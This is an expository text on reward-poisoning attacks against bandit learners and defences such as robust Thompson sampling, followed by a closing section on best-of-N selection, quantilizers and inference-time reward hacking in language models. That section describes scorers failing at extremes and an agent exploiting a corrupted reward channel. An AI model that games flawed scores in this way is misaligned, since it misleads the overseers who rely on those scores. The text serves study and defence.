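*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) points out that EXP4 becomes very slow when there are very many advisers, because the learner has to update every weight in every round. EXP4's regret also varies widely between runs, as EXP3's does. *Nonstochastic Bandits with Infinitely Many Experts* (2021) describes a variant, EXP4.P, with a regret guarantee that holds with high probability.

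### Forged results and the corruption budget

EXP3's guarantee covers only the rewards the learner sees, and forged reports can make these differ from the rewards she receives. Suppose A pays 0.8 on average and B pays 0.5, but an attacker halves every payment that A appears to make. A then looks worth 0.4 on average, so the learner settles on B. Her regret is low on the reported rewards, but in almost every round she receives 0.3 less than A pays on average.

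The damage depends on how much the attacker can falsify. Let $x_{i,t}$ be the true reward of option $i$ in round $t$ and $\tilde x_{i,t}$ the reward that the learner would see if she chose it. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, measure the corruption budget by adding up the largest change to any option's reward in each round:

$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_i \left|\tilde x_{i,t} - x_{i,t}\right|.$$

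Suppose a rule guarantees an expected regret of at most $R$ on the reported rewards. Compare the learner with any fixed option $k$. Over the whole game, falsification can make option $k$ look worse than it really was by at most $C$, and can make the learner's own choices look better by at most $C$. Therefore

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(x_{k,t}-x_{I_t,t}\right) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\tilde x_{k,t}-\tilde x_{I_t,t}\right) + 2C,$$

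and the expected true regret is at most $R + 2C$. With 10 options and 10,000 rounds, EXP3's guarantee rises from 679 to 879 if $C$ is 100, and to 2,679 if $C$ is 1,000.

No rule can avoid a loss proportional to $C$. Suppose one of two options is worth 0.6 and the other 0.5, and an attacker lowers the better one's reported reward to 0.5 for 1,000 rounds, so $C = 100$. The learner sees the same rewards whichever option is better, so in at least one of the two cases she picks the worse option at least half the time and loses at least 50, or $C/2$.

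The derivation of $2C$ relies only on EXP3's guarantee, so it also covers EXP4, Tsallis-INF and newer rules. *Follow the Perturbed Leader for Linear Bandits* (Wei, 2026) applies follow-the-perturbed-leader to bandit problems with a huge number of options. Its noise adapts to past estimates, and its regret grows with $\sqrt T$, compared with $T^{2/3}$ in the general case for earlier rules of this type. Wei doesn't discuss forged feedback, but the rule would lose at most an extra $2C$ to an attacker who has to act before each draw.

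UCB has no such protection, because its guarantee depends on uncorrupted results from the start. It bases most of its decisions on a small number of early observations. Lykouris and colleagues point out that an attacker can make a close relative of UCB permanently drop the best option by corrupting a number of early rounds that grows only with $\ln T$.

### Attacks that come after the choice

The $2C$ bound is of little use if the attacker can see each choice before falsifying its result. Jun and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, study an attacker who wants the learner to keep choosing one inferior option, the target. Whenever the learner picks another option, the attacker lowers the reported result just enough to bring that option's average safely below the target's. The attacker never changes the target's own results. Raising those instead would require far more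 falsification in total, because a successful attack makes the learner choose the target in almost every round.

*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) shows that EXP3 and every other low-regret rule are also vulnerable, even if the attacker doesn't know which rule the learner uses. In the simplest version, the attacker reports the maximum loss of 1 whenever she picks anything but the target. If the target's loss is always at least $\rho$ below 1, each of these picks adds at least $\rho$ to her regret on the reported losses. Her rule guarantees that this regret stays low, so she can pick other options only a few times.

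The table shows simulations with two options.

| Rule under attack | Rounds | Times it chose the worse option, without attack | Times it chose the worse option, under attack | Total falsification grows with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 10,000 | 6 | 9,994 | $\ln T$ |
| UCB | 10,000,000 | 156 | 9,999,998 | $\ln T$ |
| EXP3 | 1,000,000 | 14,500 | 985,000 | $\sqrt T$ |

The UCB learner tried the better option only twice, and the attacker always leaves an option's first result alone, so the attacker had to falsify only one result. That false result had to be large, however, and Jun and colleagues put no limit on its size. An attacker who had to keep results within a fixed range would need to falsify more of them.

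*Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) suggests that UCB may be the easiest rule to exploit, and that randomized rules such as ε-greedy may be harder. The difference seems small. Jun and colleagues' attacker has to alter the result each time ε-greedy explores the better option, but in their simulation that happened only about six times in 10,000 rounds.

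In Ma and Zhou's EXP3 simulation, the worse option gave the learner a loss of 0.5 each time she chose it, and she lost about 490,000 in total. The attacker's falsifications added up to only about 14,500. This is consistent with the $2C$ bound because the attacker was ready to change the better option's loss from 0 to 1 in every round, which made $C$ 1,000,000. It had to make the change only when the learner picked that option.

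Learning fast is a disadvantage against an attacker who can wait for the draw before altering the result. Ma and Zhou note that their attack needs less tampering and becomes more effective as the learner's regret guarantee improves. Jun and colleagues prove that an attacker who knows the options' true averages can control any rule with logarithmic regret, using a total amount of tampering that grows only logarithmically. This applies to Tsallis-INF when results are otherwise honest and stable. A rule that quickly stops trying bad options also quickly stops trying good ones that someone has made to look bad, and the attacker then has no more results to alter.

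Following expert advice doesn't solve the problem either. *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (2020) describes an attack in which forged results convince the learner that an adviser who favours the attacker's options is the best one.

### Rules that tolerate some forgery

A learner can defend herself without randomizing, but she has to know the attacker's budget $C$, or at least an upper limit on it. After $n$ tries of an option, the attacker can have shifted its average by at most $C/n$, so she widens the option's margin of uncertainty by that amount. To rule out an option that is worse by $\Delta$, she then needs extra tries in proportion to $C/\Delta$. Each extra try adds $\Delta$ to her regret, so the total extra regret is proportional to $C$ for each inferior option. This works even if the attacker sees her choices, because the limit on the shift still holds.

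The algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues works without being given the total corruption $C$. It runs several copies of a rule that eliminates options, and draws one copy at random to make each choice. Copies that are drawn more often learn faster. If $C$ is 100, a copy that makes one choice in 100 receives only about 1 unit of corruption on average, so its conclusions are nearly as reliable as if nobody had interfered. When a slow copy eliminates an option, the faster copies have to drop it too. The attacker can't concentrate on the slow copies because it must corrupt the results before the copy is drawn. Without corruption, regret is only slightly worse than UCB's, but with corruption the regret bound is roughly $KC$ times as large, where $K$ is the number of options.

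Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, replaced this multiplication with an addition. Their algorithm, BARBAR, works in stages of increasing length. It tries options that did badly in the last stage less often, but never drops them. It also forgets everything from before the last stage, so early forgeries can't do lasting damage. Its regret is at most a constant times

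$$KC + \sum_{i}\frac{(\ln T)^2}{\Delta_i},$$

where the sum runs over the inferior options and the expression leaves out smaller logarithmic factors.

With 10 options, 10,000 rounds and 95 percent confidence, BARBAR's published settings make its first stage about 102,000 rounds long. BARBAR chooses uniformly at random throughout that stage, so a learner with 10,000 rounds would never get beyond random choice. She could shorten the stage by using a smaller constant, but the proof wouldn't cover it. EXP3 also has a smaller corruption term, $2C$ compared with a multiple of $KC$ for BARBAR, so BARBAR is attractive mainly for very long games in which most results are honest.

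Tsallis-INF looks like the better default. Zimmert and Seldin prove that it also achieves the optimal rate when an attacker corrupts otherwise stable results, without needing the attacker's corruption budget as an input. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) gives the first corruption-robust algorithms for a more complicated kind of feedback, in which a user looks down a ranked list and clicks on the first attractive item.

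Even low regret on the true rewards doesn't protect against every kind of manipulation. Ma and Zhou give the example of two products that customers click on equally often. A fair recommendation system would show each half the time, but one seller might manipulate the feedback so that the system always shows his. The system loses no clicks, so its regret is zero, and a rule designed only to keep regret low need not prevent this.

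## Thompson sampling and what forged evidence does to it

In EXP3 and Tsallis-INF, a formula sets how much the learner randomizes. In Thompson sampling, the randomness comes from her uncertainty, so she experiments while she doesn't know which option is best and stops as she becomes sure. This works very well when the results are genuine, but an attacker can make her sure of something false by forging results.

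### The algorithm

Suppose each option either succeeds or fails when the learner tries it, with a fixed success rate that she doesn't know. She starts by treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $S$ successes and $F$ failures, Bayes' rule gives her a *Beta distribution* over the option's success rate, written Beta$(S+1, F+1)$. Its mean is $(S+1)/(S+F+2)$, and it gets narrower as results come in. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2012) gives the algorithm as follows.

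1. Give every option zero successes and zero failures.
2. For each option, draw a value at random from Beta$(S+1, F+1)$, using that option's counts.
3. Choose the option with the highest draw.
4. Add 1 to that option's successes or failures, depending on the result, and go back to step 2.

The draws in step 2 form one random guess at all the success rates, and the learner chooses whichever option is best in that guess. Her probability of choosing an option therefore equals the probability she assigns to its being the best, which is why Thompson sampling counts as probability matching. In an example from *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, one option has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 tries, a second in 400 of 1,000 and a third in 2 of 5. The algorithm chooses them with probabilities of about 82, 0 and 18 percent. The second and third options have the same success rate, but only the third has been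 tried so few times that it might still be better than the first. Argmax would never try the third option, and ε-greedy would try the second as often as the third.

The tutorial warns against confusing a plausible success rate with a plausible result. Suppose a learner knows that two options succeed 60 and 40 percent of the time. If she simulates one result for each before each choice, takes the option that succeeded, and tosses a coin to break ties, she will choose the worse option 40 percent of the time forever, like the people who match frequencies in the lamp task.

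### With honest results

Agrawal and Goyal prove that with $N$ options and $T$ rounds, expected regret is at most a constant times $\sqrt{NT\ln T}$. This is close to the $\sqrt{NT}$ growth that no bandit rule can avoid. They also prove that if the success rates stay fixed while the game gets longer, regret grows essentially as

$$\ln T \sum_i \frac{\Delta_i}{d(\mu_i,\mu^*)}, \qquad d(\mu_i,\mu^*) = \mu_i\ln\frac{\mu_i}{\mu^*} + (1-\mu_i)\ln\frac{1-\mu_i}{1-\mu^*}.$$

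Here $\mu^*$ is the best success rate, $\mu_i$ is the rate of an inferior option, and $\Delta_i$ is the difference between them. $d$ measures how quickly results from the inferior option show that its rate is not $\mu^*$. This growth rate matches a long-run lower bound that Lai and Robbins had proved for bandit algorithms. With success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the expression is about 23 for 10,000 rounds, compared with 279 for the UCB guarantee quoted earlier. The comparison somewhat favors Thompson sampling, because the expression omits terms in its full bound that matter in short games.

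*On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) helps to explain why honest results rarely make the learner almost certain of something false, though bad luck can still mislead her. Suppose she has a list of possible descriptions of the options, one of which is true. As long as the results are honest, the odds she gives against the true description stay the same on average from one round to the next. If those odds start out even, the chance that they ever reach 19 to 1 is at most 1 in 19.

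However, the learner's regret depends heavily on the odds she starts with. Liu and Li study the case of two options and two possible descriptions. If she gives the true description a small prior probability $p$, her worst-case regret grows as $\sqrt{T/p}$, so lowering $p$ from 1/2 to 1/200 makes it about ten times as large. If $p$ is close to 1, her worst-case regret grows only as $\sqrt{(1-p)T}$.

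The usual guarantees assume a vague prior, such as the uniform one above, which avoids this problem by making the learner try every option often enough. According to *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025), a prior that gives the best option too small a chance of being best can keep the regret per round from ever shrinking to zero. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) bounds the regret per round by the usual term for Thompson sampling, which shrinks as the number of rounds grows, plus a penalty for a wrong prior that does not shrink.

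### A hundred forged successes

Suppose option A has succeeded in 60 of 100 tries and option B in 40 of 100, and these records reflect their true success rates. The learner thinks B has about a 0.2 percent chance of being better, so she almost always chooses A. An attacker then adds forged successes to B's record.

| Forged successes | B's apparent record | Argmax chooses | Chance that Thompson sampling chooses B |
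|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 of 100 | A | 0.2% |
| 25 | 65 of 125 | A | 12% |
| 50 | 90 of 150 | either (tied) | 50% |
| 75 | 115 of 175 | B | 83% |
| 100 | 140 of 200 | B | 96% |
| 200 | 240 of 300 | B | over 99.9% |

With 100 forgeries, argmax chooses B every time and Thompson sampling almost every time. A small forgery does more harm under Thompson sampling, because it doesn't change which option argmax chooses. A learner using Thompson sampling randomizes only as much as she doubts which option is better, and forged results reduce her doubt just as real ones do. Soft selection with a sharpness of 5, applied to the apparent success rates of 70 and 60 percent, would choose B only 62 percent of the time, because it doesn't take the number of tries into account. But it would still choose B 27 percent of the time with the honest records.

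After the 100 forgeries, the learner's belief about B is Beta(141, 61). She would have the same belief if she had started with Beta(101, 1) instead of a uniform prior and seen only the honest results. Forged evidence therefore has the same effect as a badly chosen prior, and Liu and Li's reassuring result about the odds no longer applies.

She can recover from this attack because she now tries B often, and its real results bring its average down. After about 100 honest tries, B's average is back to 60 percent, level with A's, and she has lost about 20 successes. An attacker does far more damage by adding 100 forged failures to A instead. She again starts with a 96 percent chance of choosing B, but now B's honest results only confirm that it succeeds 40 percent of the time. Once she is sure of that, she tries A about once in 500 rounds. A needs about 100 honest tries to draw level. She tries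 it more often as its record improves, but a rough calculation suggests that catching up still takes several thousand rounds.

Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, build a general attack on this weakness. Their attacker can't alter genuine feedback but can add fake records about any option, as a restaurant owner might by inventing customers who give rivals bad reviews. The attacker waits until the learner has tried a good option a certain number of times, then adds enough of the lowest possible ratings to push its average below that of the option the attacker is promoting. After that, the learner seldom tries the good option again. The number of fake records grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so their share of the data shrinks toward zero. The proofs cover Thompson sampling, ε-greedy and UCB.

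The timing of forged evidence matters as much as its quantity. In an experiment with UCB and ratings of ten films, Zeng and colleagues' attack made the learner choose the least popular film in 99.68 percent of a million rounds. When they added the same fake ratings at random times, the learner chose that film in only 0.02 percent of rounds, probably because most of the fakes arrived after the better films already had many genuine ratings. Spreading the fakes over several small, well-timed batches worked as well as adding them all at once, so a filter that looks only for sudden bursts of bad reviews might not catch them.

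An attacker with access to the stored data needs to change very little. In simulations for *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2019), an attacker altered past rewards so that the learner would choose the worst option next. Against Thompson sampling, the changes were less than 5 percent of the size of the original rewards, compared with 2 percent for UCB and 10 percent for ε-greedy.

One partial defence is to collect honest results about options the learner didn't choose. Zeng and colleagues note that such results dilute the fakes. If the honest results keep arriving at a steady rate, the attacker may have to keep forging at a steady rate too.

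### Allowing for the damage

Xu, Wang and Singh propose a repair in *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks*. In their model, the attacker sees each choice before changing its result, and the corruption budget $C$ counts only the changes actually made. The learner picks a number $\bar C$ that she hopes is at least as large as $C$. She then assumes, for every option, that the attacker has used all of $\bar C$ to make that option look worse.

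Xu and colleagues use normal distributions instead of Beta distributions. If the learner has tried an option $k$ times and its reported rewards add up to $R$, she draws its value from a normal distribution with

$$\text{mean } \frac{R+\bar C}{k+1} \quad\text{and variance } \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

With $\bar C = 0$ this is ordinary Thompson sampling. Otherwise it adds $\bar C/(k+1)$ to the mean, a bonus that shrinks as she tries the option more often.

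Suppose again that A and B have 60 and 40 real successes in 100 tries each, and an attacker turns 30 of A's successes into failures, which makes A look worse than B. With $\bar C = 30$, both options get the same bonus, so A still ranks below B at first. The person choosing then tries B another 400 times, and its success rate stays at 40 percent.

| | Mean for A | Mean for B | Chance of choosing A |
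|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tries each, no bonus | 0.30 | 0.40 | 24% |
| 100 tries each, with bonus | 0.59 | 0.69 | 24% |
| 400 more tries of B, no bonus | 0.30 | 0.40 | 17% |
| 400 more tries of B, with bonus | 0.59 | 0.46 | 89% |

B's bonus has almost disappeared and A's hasn't, so she goes back to A and can learn its real success rate. The bonus helps because it stops her from abandoning an option that an attacker may have made look bad. If the attacker makes a bad option look good, she learns that it's bad by trying it.

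If $\bar C$ is at least $C$, expected regret is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{NT\ln N} + N\bar C + N.$$

With 10 options and 10,000 rounds, the first term is 480. If $\bar C$ is 100, the second is 1,000, whether or not anyone attacks. The constant includes $e^{64}$, or about $6\times10^{27}$, so the theorem describes how regret grows but gives no useful bound for a game of realistic length. The practical evidence comes from simulations with 5 options, 5,000 rounds and a corruption budget of 25. The regret of ordinary Thompson sampling and UCB kept rising quickly throughout the game, while that of the repaired version soon levelled off.

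A learner who doesn't know the attacker's budget can set $\bar C = \sqrt{T\ln N/N}$. The term $N\bar C$ then equals the first term, so the protection at most roughly doubles the bound on regret. With 10 options and 10,000 rounds, $\bar C$ is 48. If the attacker's budget exceeds $\bar C$, the only guarantee left is the trivial one that regret can't exceed the number of rounds. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, regret rose sharply once the budget passed a threshold. The repair is still worthwhile against the attacks on ordinary learners described earlier, some of which needed a total falsification that grew only with $\ln T$.

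As with the widened uncertainty margins described earlier, the learner's protection comes from assuming a limit on the falsification, and the repair doesn't depend on randomness.

### Beliefs about an opponent

Thompson sampling does much better against an adversary if the learner sees every option's result and the adversary chooses the real results instead of forging reports. In *Thompson Sampling for Adversarial Bit Prediction*, Lewi, Kaplan and Mansour (2019) study the lamp task with an adversary choosing the colours. The learner starts with a uniform prior, draws a value from her belief about the share of reds, and guesses red if the value is above one half. They prove that her regret never grows faster than $\sqrt T$.

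The worst sequences for the Thompson sampler have one of each colour in every pair of rounds for most of the game, then end with a run of a single colour. Over 10,000 rounds, the worst sequence gives it a regret of about 78, while follow-the-leader can have a regret of about 5,000 on an alternating sequence. The Thompson sampler guesses each colour about half the time near a tie, and strongly favours one only when that colour is many rounds ahead, so the adversary gains little by alternating the colours.

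The best possible guarantee for this game is about 40, and a learner can reach it with a different kind of probability matching. *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice* (Gravin, Peres and Sivan, 2014) shows that with two sources, the optimal rule is to follow each one with the probability that it would finish in the lead if a fair coin decided who wins each remaining round. The learner's uncertainty is about the future, not about which source has the higher success rate. If one source is 10 ahead, she follows the other about 46 percent of the time with 10,000 rounds left, and about 16 percent of the time with 100 left.

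The coin-tossing opponent is the most damaging one, and every learner does equally badly against it. Gravin and colleagues prove that the rule designed for this opponent also has the lowest possible worst-case regret against all others. They prove a similar result for three sources in a game that ends at a random time. For six or more sources, Calder and Drenska also rule out every fixed random mixture of the ranking patterns mentioned earlier. They don't identify the optimal opponent, so the learner can't simply imagine it.

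*An Adversarial Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Full-information Online Learning* (Terenin and Negrea, 2025) shows that a simpler imaginary opponent is good enough. In each round, the learner simulates every option's remaining rewards as independent normal draws with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, adds them to the real totals so far, and chooses the option with the highest sum. This is a form of follow-the-perturbed-leader in which the noise represents the rewards still to come.

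Terenin and Negrea split her regret into two parts. *Prior regret* is what she would expect to suffer if the real opponent behaved like the imaginary one. The imaginary opponent favours no option, so this is just the expected lead of the luckiest option over the average. For $N$ options it is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2T\ln N}.$$

*Excess regret* is how much worse she does because the real opponent is different. It can be negative if the real opponent is easier than the imaginary one. Otherwise it depends on how far a single real result can change what she does, and random noise makes her choice probabilities change gradually. With rewards between −1 and 1, it is at most

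$$\frac{2}{\sigma}\sqrt{2T\ln N}.$$

For any fixed $\sigma$, both parts grow as $\sqrt{T\ln N}$, which matches the rate for multiplicative weights and is the best possible in general. If $\sigma$ is very small, the learner expects few surprises and behaves like follow-the-leader. Her prior regret is then tiny, but the bound on her excess regret is huge. If $\sigma$ is very large, the imaginary future outweighs the real record and she chooses almost at random.

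Terenin and Negrea also extend the method to infinitely many options, such as every price between 0 and 1. The learner then simulates a future in which similar prices earn similar rewards. If rewards lie between $-\beta$ and $\beta$ and change by at most $\lambda$ times the difference between two prices, the regret bound grows as $\sqrt{T\ln(1+\lambda)}$ for a fixed $\beta$.

A learner who imagines an opponent reacts much less to forged results, at least while many rounds remain. Suppose A again has 60 successes and B has 40, but she now sees both options' results in every round. An attacker then adds 100 to B's total.

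| What the learner is uncertain about | Chance of choosing B before the forgery | Chance of choosing B after it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed success rates | 0.2% | 96% |
| A coin-tossing opponent, 10,000 rounds left | 42% | 79% |
| A coin-tossing opponent, 100 rounds left | 2% | almost 100% |

This caution increases her regret when nobody interferes. Suppose she sees both results in each of 10,000 rounds, and the options' true success rates are 60 and 40 percent. Her regret is about 40 if she imagines the opponent from the start, compared with about 2 if she holds beliefs about fixed success rates. As with EXP3, forgery can increase her true regret by as much as $2C$, provided that the attacker must act before her draw.

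These results don't contradict the successful attacks on Thompson sampling, which relied on the learner seeing only the result of the option she chose. But the prior matters even when she sees every result. In the lamp task, a uniform prior keeps her regret to about 78 over 10,000 rounds. If she instead starts with Beta(1001, 1), as if she had already seen a thousand reds, and the lamp shows green every time, she guesses wrong for about the first 1,000 rounds. Knowing that a learner uses Thompson sampling therefore tells you little about how robust she is unless you also know her prior. The same is partly true of other rules. Liu and Li point out that if a learner uses her prior probabilities as the starting weights in EXP4, its worst-case guarantee depends on them in almost the same way.

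## Picking one of many AI outputs by an imperfect score

The learning rules described so far all depend on seeing the results of past choices. A developer who has an AI model write many answers to the same question and picks one by its proxy score may never see those results. The scorer, often another model trained on human ratings, can then keep making the same mistake.

In *best-of-N*, a developer draws $N$ outputs from the model and takes the one with the highest score, which is argmax over those outputs. Soft selection also draws $N$ outputs but picks one at random, favouring higher scores. *Quantilizing*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a paper for a 2016 workshop, picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of a trusted distribution, ranked by score. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, gives an example of a trusted distribution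 in which actions are weighted by how likely a human is to take them. When $q = 1$, the quantilizer samples from the whole trusted distribution, and as $q$ shrinks it approaches argmax. A developer who trusts her model's ordinary outputs can approximate a 10 percent quantilizer by drawing 100 of them and picking one at random from the ten with the highest scores.

### The winner's curse

If 100 outputs are equally good and each score has an independent standard normal error, the highest score overstates its output's quality by about 2.5 on average, because the output with the largest positive error gets the highest score. With 1,000 outputs, the overstatement is about 3.2. This is called the *winner's curse*, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

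The curse is a good reason to distrust the winning score, but it isn't a reason to pick a different output. Suppose true quality also varies, following a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$, and every score $s$ has an independent normal error with variance $\sigma^2$. By Bayes' rule, the best estimate of an output's quality is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,s.$$

The fraction is the same for every output, so the output with the highest score also has the highest estimated quality. With both variances equal to 1, the top score among 100 outputs averages 3.55, and the true quality of that output averages 1.77. Picking at random among the ten highest scores gives an average true quality of 1.22, so randomizing the choice lowers quality and has no benefit in this case.

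Correcting the scores can change the order of the outputs if some scores are noisier than others. With $\tau^2 = 1$, a score of 3 with an error variance of 4 implies an expected quality of 0.6, while a score of 2 with an error variance of 0.25 implies 1.6. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives a more extreme case, in which quality is standard normal and the scorer adds or subtracts 10 with equal probability. An output that scores 10.5 is almost certainly worth 0.5, and one that scores −8 is almost certainly worth 2. In both cases the developer should correct the scores and then pick the output with the highest corrected score, which is still argmax.

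Softening the choice can help when very high scores are a sign of error and the person choosing doesn't know how to correct for it. *Embedded Agency* calls this *extremal Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimize for it. A score may track quality well among ordinary outputs and fail suddenly among extreme ones, so tests on ordinary outputs are unlikely to reveal the problem. Good enough prior beliefs would also solve it, but it is hard to trust a prior to account for the flaws of outputs selected for looking good under that prior.

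### One forged score among a hundred

Suppose a developer has 100 candidates. Ninety-nine have a score of 0, and someone has forged a score of 10 for the last one. Argmax always picks the forgery. Soft selection with a sharpness of 1 picks it with probability

$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10}+99} \approx 99.6\%.$$

A random draw from the top 10 percent picks it 10 percent of the time.

Soft selection does so badly because its probabilities depend on the size of the score. A forged score of 3 would win only 17 percent of the time and a score of 5 would win 60 percent, so the forger only needs to choose a large enough number. Lowering the sharpness doesn't help if the forger can choose any number. The quantilizer uses only the ranking, so a forged score of a million is no more likely to be picked than one just above everyone else's.

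Limiting the range of the scores gives soft selection some of the same protection. If no score can exceed 1, it picks the forgery only 2.7 percent of the time at a sharpness of 1. But it would pick a single excellent output with an honest score of 1 just as rarely, because it treats forged and honest scores alike. The quantilizer has the same problem and picks a uniquely good output 10 percent of the time.

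Whether the protection justifies the loss in average quality depends on how likely a forgery is and how bad the forged output would be. Suppose the scorer is accurate, quality is standard normal, and there is some chance that a forger has replaced one of the 100 outputs with his own and given it the top score. Without a forgery, argmax gets an average quality of 2.51 and a random draw from the top ten gets 1.73. If the forged output is average, with a quality of 0, argmax is still better unless the chance of a forgery is above about 33 percent. If the forged output has a quality of −20, that threshold falls to about 4 percent.

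A quantilizer protects against the forger only if he controls few of the candidates. If he controls five of the 100 and gives them the top scores, the draw from the top ten picks one of his half the time, and if he controls ten, it always does. A developer who accepts candidates from strangers therefore can't rely on a quantilizer, because a stranger can submit as many as he likes.

### How quantilizing limits harm

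Let $D(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under the trusted distribution and $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards everything below the top fraction $q$ and scales up the rest by $1/q$, so no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. If $c(a) \ge 0$ is the harm that action $a$ does, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

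A quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the trusted distribution. If one ordinary output in 1,000 is dangerous, a 10 percent quantilizer picks a dangerous one at most 1 percent of the time, and a 1 percent quantilizer at most 10 percent of the time. The risk reaches this bound when all the dangerous outputs are in the top fraction, which happens when the scorer rates them highly. The bound holds even if no one knows which outputs are dangerous or how the scorer goes wrong.

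MIRI reports Taylor's proof that no rule gets a higher expected score than a quantilizer within this limit on harm. The proof assumes that nobody knows where the harm lies and that there is no ceiling on how bad one action can be. A rule that makes some action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under $D$ breaks the limit if all the harm lies in that action. Every acceptable rule must therefore keep the probability of each action $a$ at or below $D(a)/q$. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score under that cap by giving the top-ranked actions their maximum probability and working down the ranking until the probabilities add up to 1.

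Best-of-$N$ has a similar cap. An output can win only if it is among the $N$ draws, so its probability rises at most $N$-fold. Best-of-10 and a 10 percent quantilizer therefore have the same limit on harm, but on average best-of-10 picks an output at the 91st percentile of scores and the quantilizer picks one at the 95th. With an accurate scorer and normally distributed quality, a 10 percent quantilizer's outputs average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean and a 1 percent quantilizer's average 2.67, but the 1 percent quantilizer's limit on harm is ten times higher.

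This makes $q$ hard to choose. *Embedded Agency* compares the method to picking at random from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. It warns that stricter selection will seem to improve performance while the risk grows, possibly until a sudden failure. It also asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its expected error.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) imagine a cleaning robot that gets the maximum reward signal whenever it stands in the shower, because water short-circuits its sensor. The robot can't rule out that the shower reward is real and the reward for baking cakes is false. For any set of observed rewards, there is a possible world in which the true rewards are as observed and another in which they are reversed. The paper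 uses this symmetry to prove that, if no possibility is ruled out, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest that any policy could have. It also finds that quantilizing may help if good states greatly outnumber corrupted ones. For example, if 300 states appear to have high rewards and at most ten of those are corrupted, a random choice among the 300 has at most a one in 30 chance of picking a corrupted state.

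MIRI mentions that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the guarantee weakens with each step, because the caps multiply. If a quantilizer draws from the top half at each of 20 steps, a particular sequence of 20 actions can become $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as likely as under the trusted distribution. A plan that humans would almost never carry out can then become likely, even though each step looks fairly normal.

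Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, finds another limitation. Carey treats true value as the score plus a hidden part that human demonstrations convey. Quantilizing has the best guarantee when the hidden part has a ceiling. Without a ceiling, a few demonstrations with enormous hidden value could make the average look fine even though others were terrible. If the hidden part has a floor instead, an action can't be much worse than its score, so the best guarantee comes from either plain imitation or plain maximizing. If it has neither a ceiling nor a floor, only imitation has any guarantee.

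Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot had to move forward without falling, but its score measured only how far it leaned forward. The agent trained to maximize the score leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers, trained on the top-scoring human demonstrations, did better than the maximizing agent on all three tasks. Compared with an agent that imitated all the demonstrations, the 1 percent quantilizer did much better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks, a car stuck between hills and a pinball game. The theory gave quantilizers a guarantee only in pinball.

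### When more candidates make the choice worse

With a perfect scorer, extra candidates can only help. With an imperfect one, the developer may be better off drawing fewer. Suppose an output's true quality equals its score's percentile, written as a number from 0 to 1, except that the top 1 percent of outputs are worthless. The average true quality under best-of-N is then

$$\frac{N}{N+1}\times 0.99^{\,N+1}.$$

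This is 0.49 for a single output and 0.81 for the best of 10. For the best of 100 it is 0.36, which is worse than using the first output the model produces.

According to a theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025), average true quality changes direction at most once as $N$ grows. It can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall steadily. Which of these happens depends on whether true quality rises or falls with the score at the bottom and at the top of the score's range.

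They state the theorem for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose an output is worth 1 if its score lies between the 45th and 55th percentiles or between the 98.5th and 99.5th, and 0 otherwise. The highest-scoring output is then worth 0.11 on average when picked from one output, 0.12 from two, 0.08 from six, 0.39 from 100 and 0.01 from 1,000, so the average changes direction three times. The conclusion holds when true quality rises with the score up to some point and falls after it, as is usually assumed of a scorer that fails at the extremes.

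Not every flawed scorer causes a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a scorer that adds the same constant to every output's score. All its scores are wrong, but it still ranks the outputs perfectly, so drawing more candidates never hurts.

When there is a single peak, a developer can look for it. Khalaf and colleagues offer a method called HedgeTune, which takes a sample of outputs with both their scores and their true quality and calculates the best setting. For soft selection, the best sharpness is the one at which

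$$\mathrm{Cov}(\text{true quality},\ \text{score percentile}) = 0$$

among the outputs that the rule selects. A positive covariance means that the higher-scoring outputs among them still tend to be better, so it is worth choosing more sharply. A negative one means that the rule has gone too far. They also propose drawing the number of candidates at random before taking the highest score, which closely approximates soft selection from the model's whole range of outputs.

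HedgeTune relies on some of the feedback that this problem was assumed to lack, though only once. The developer needs true ratings for a sample of outputs, perhaps from experts or from a scorer too expensive for everyday use. How well the chosen setting works then depends on how closely that sample resembles later outputs. A source who learns the setting can also change its behaviour in response.

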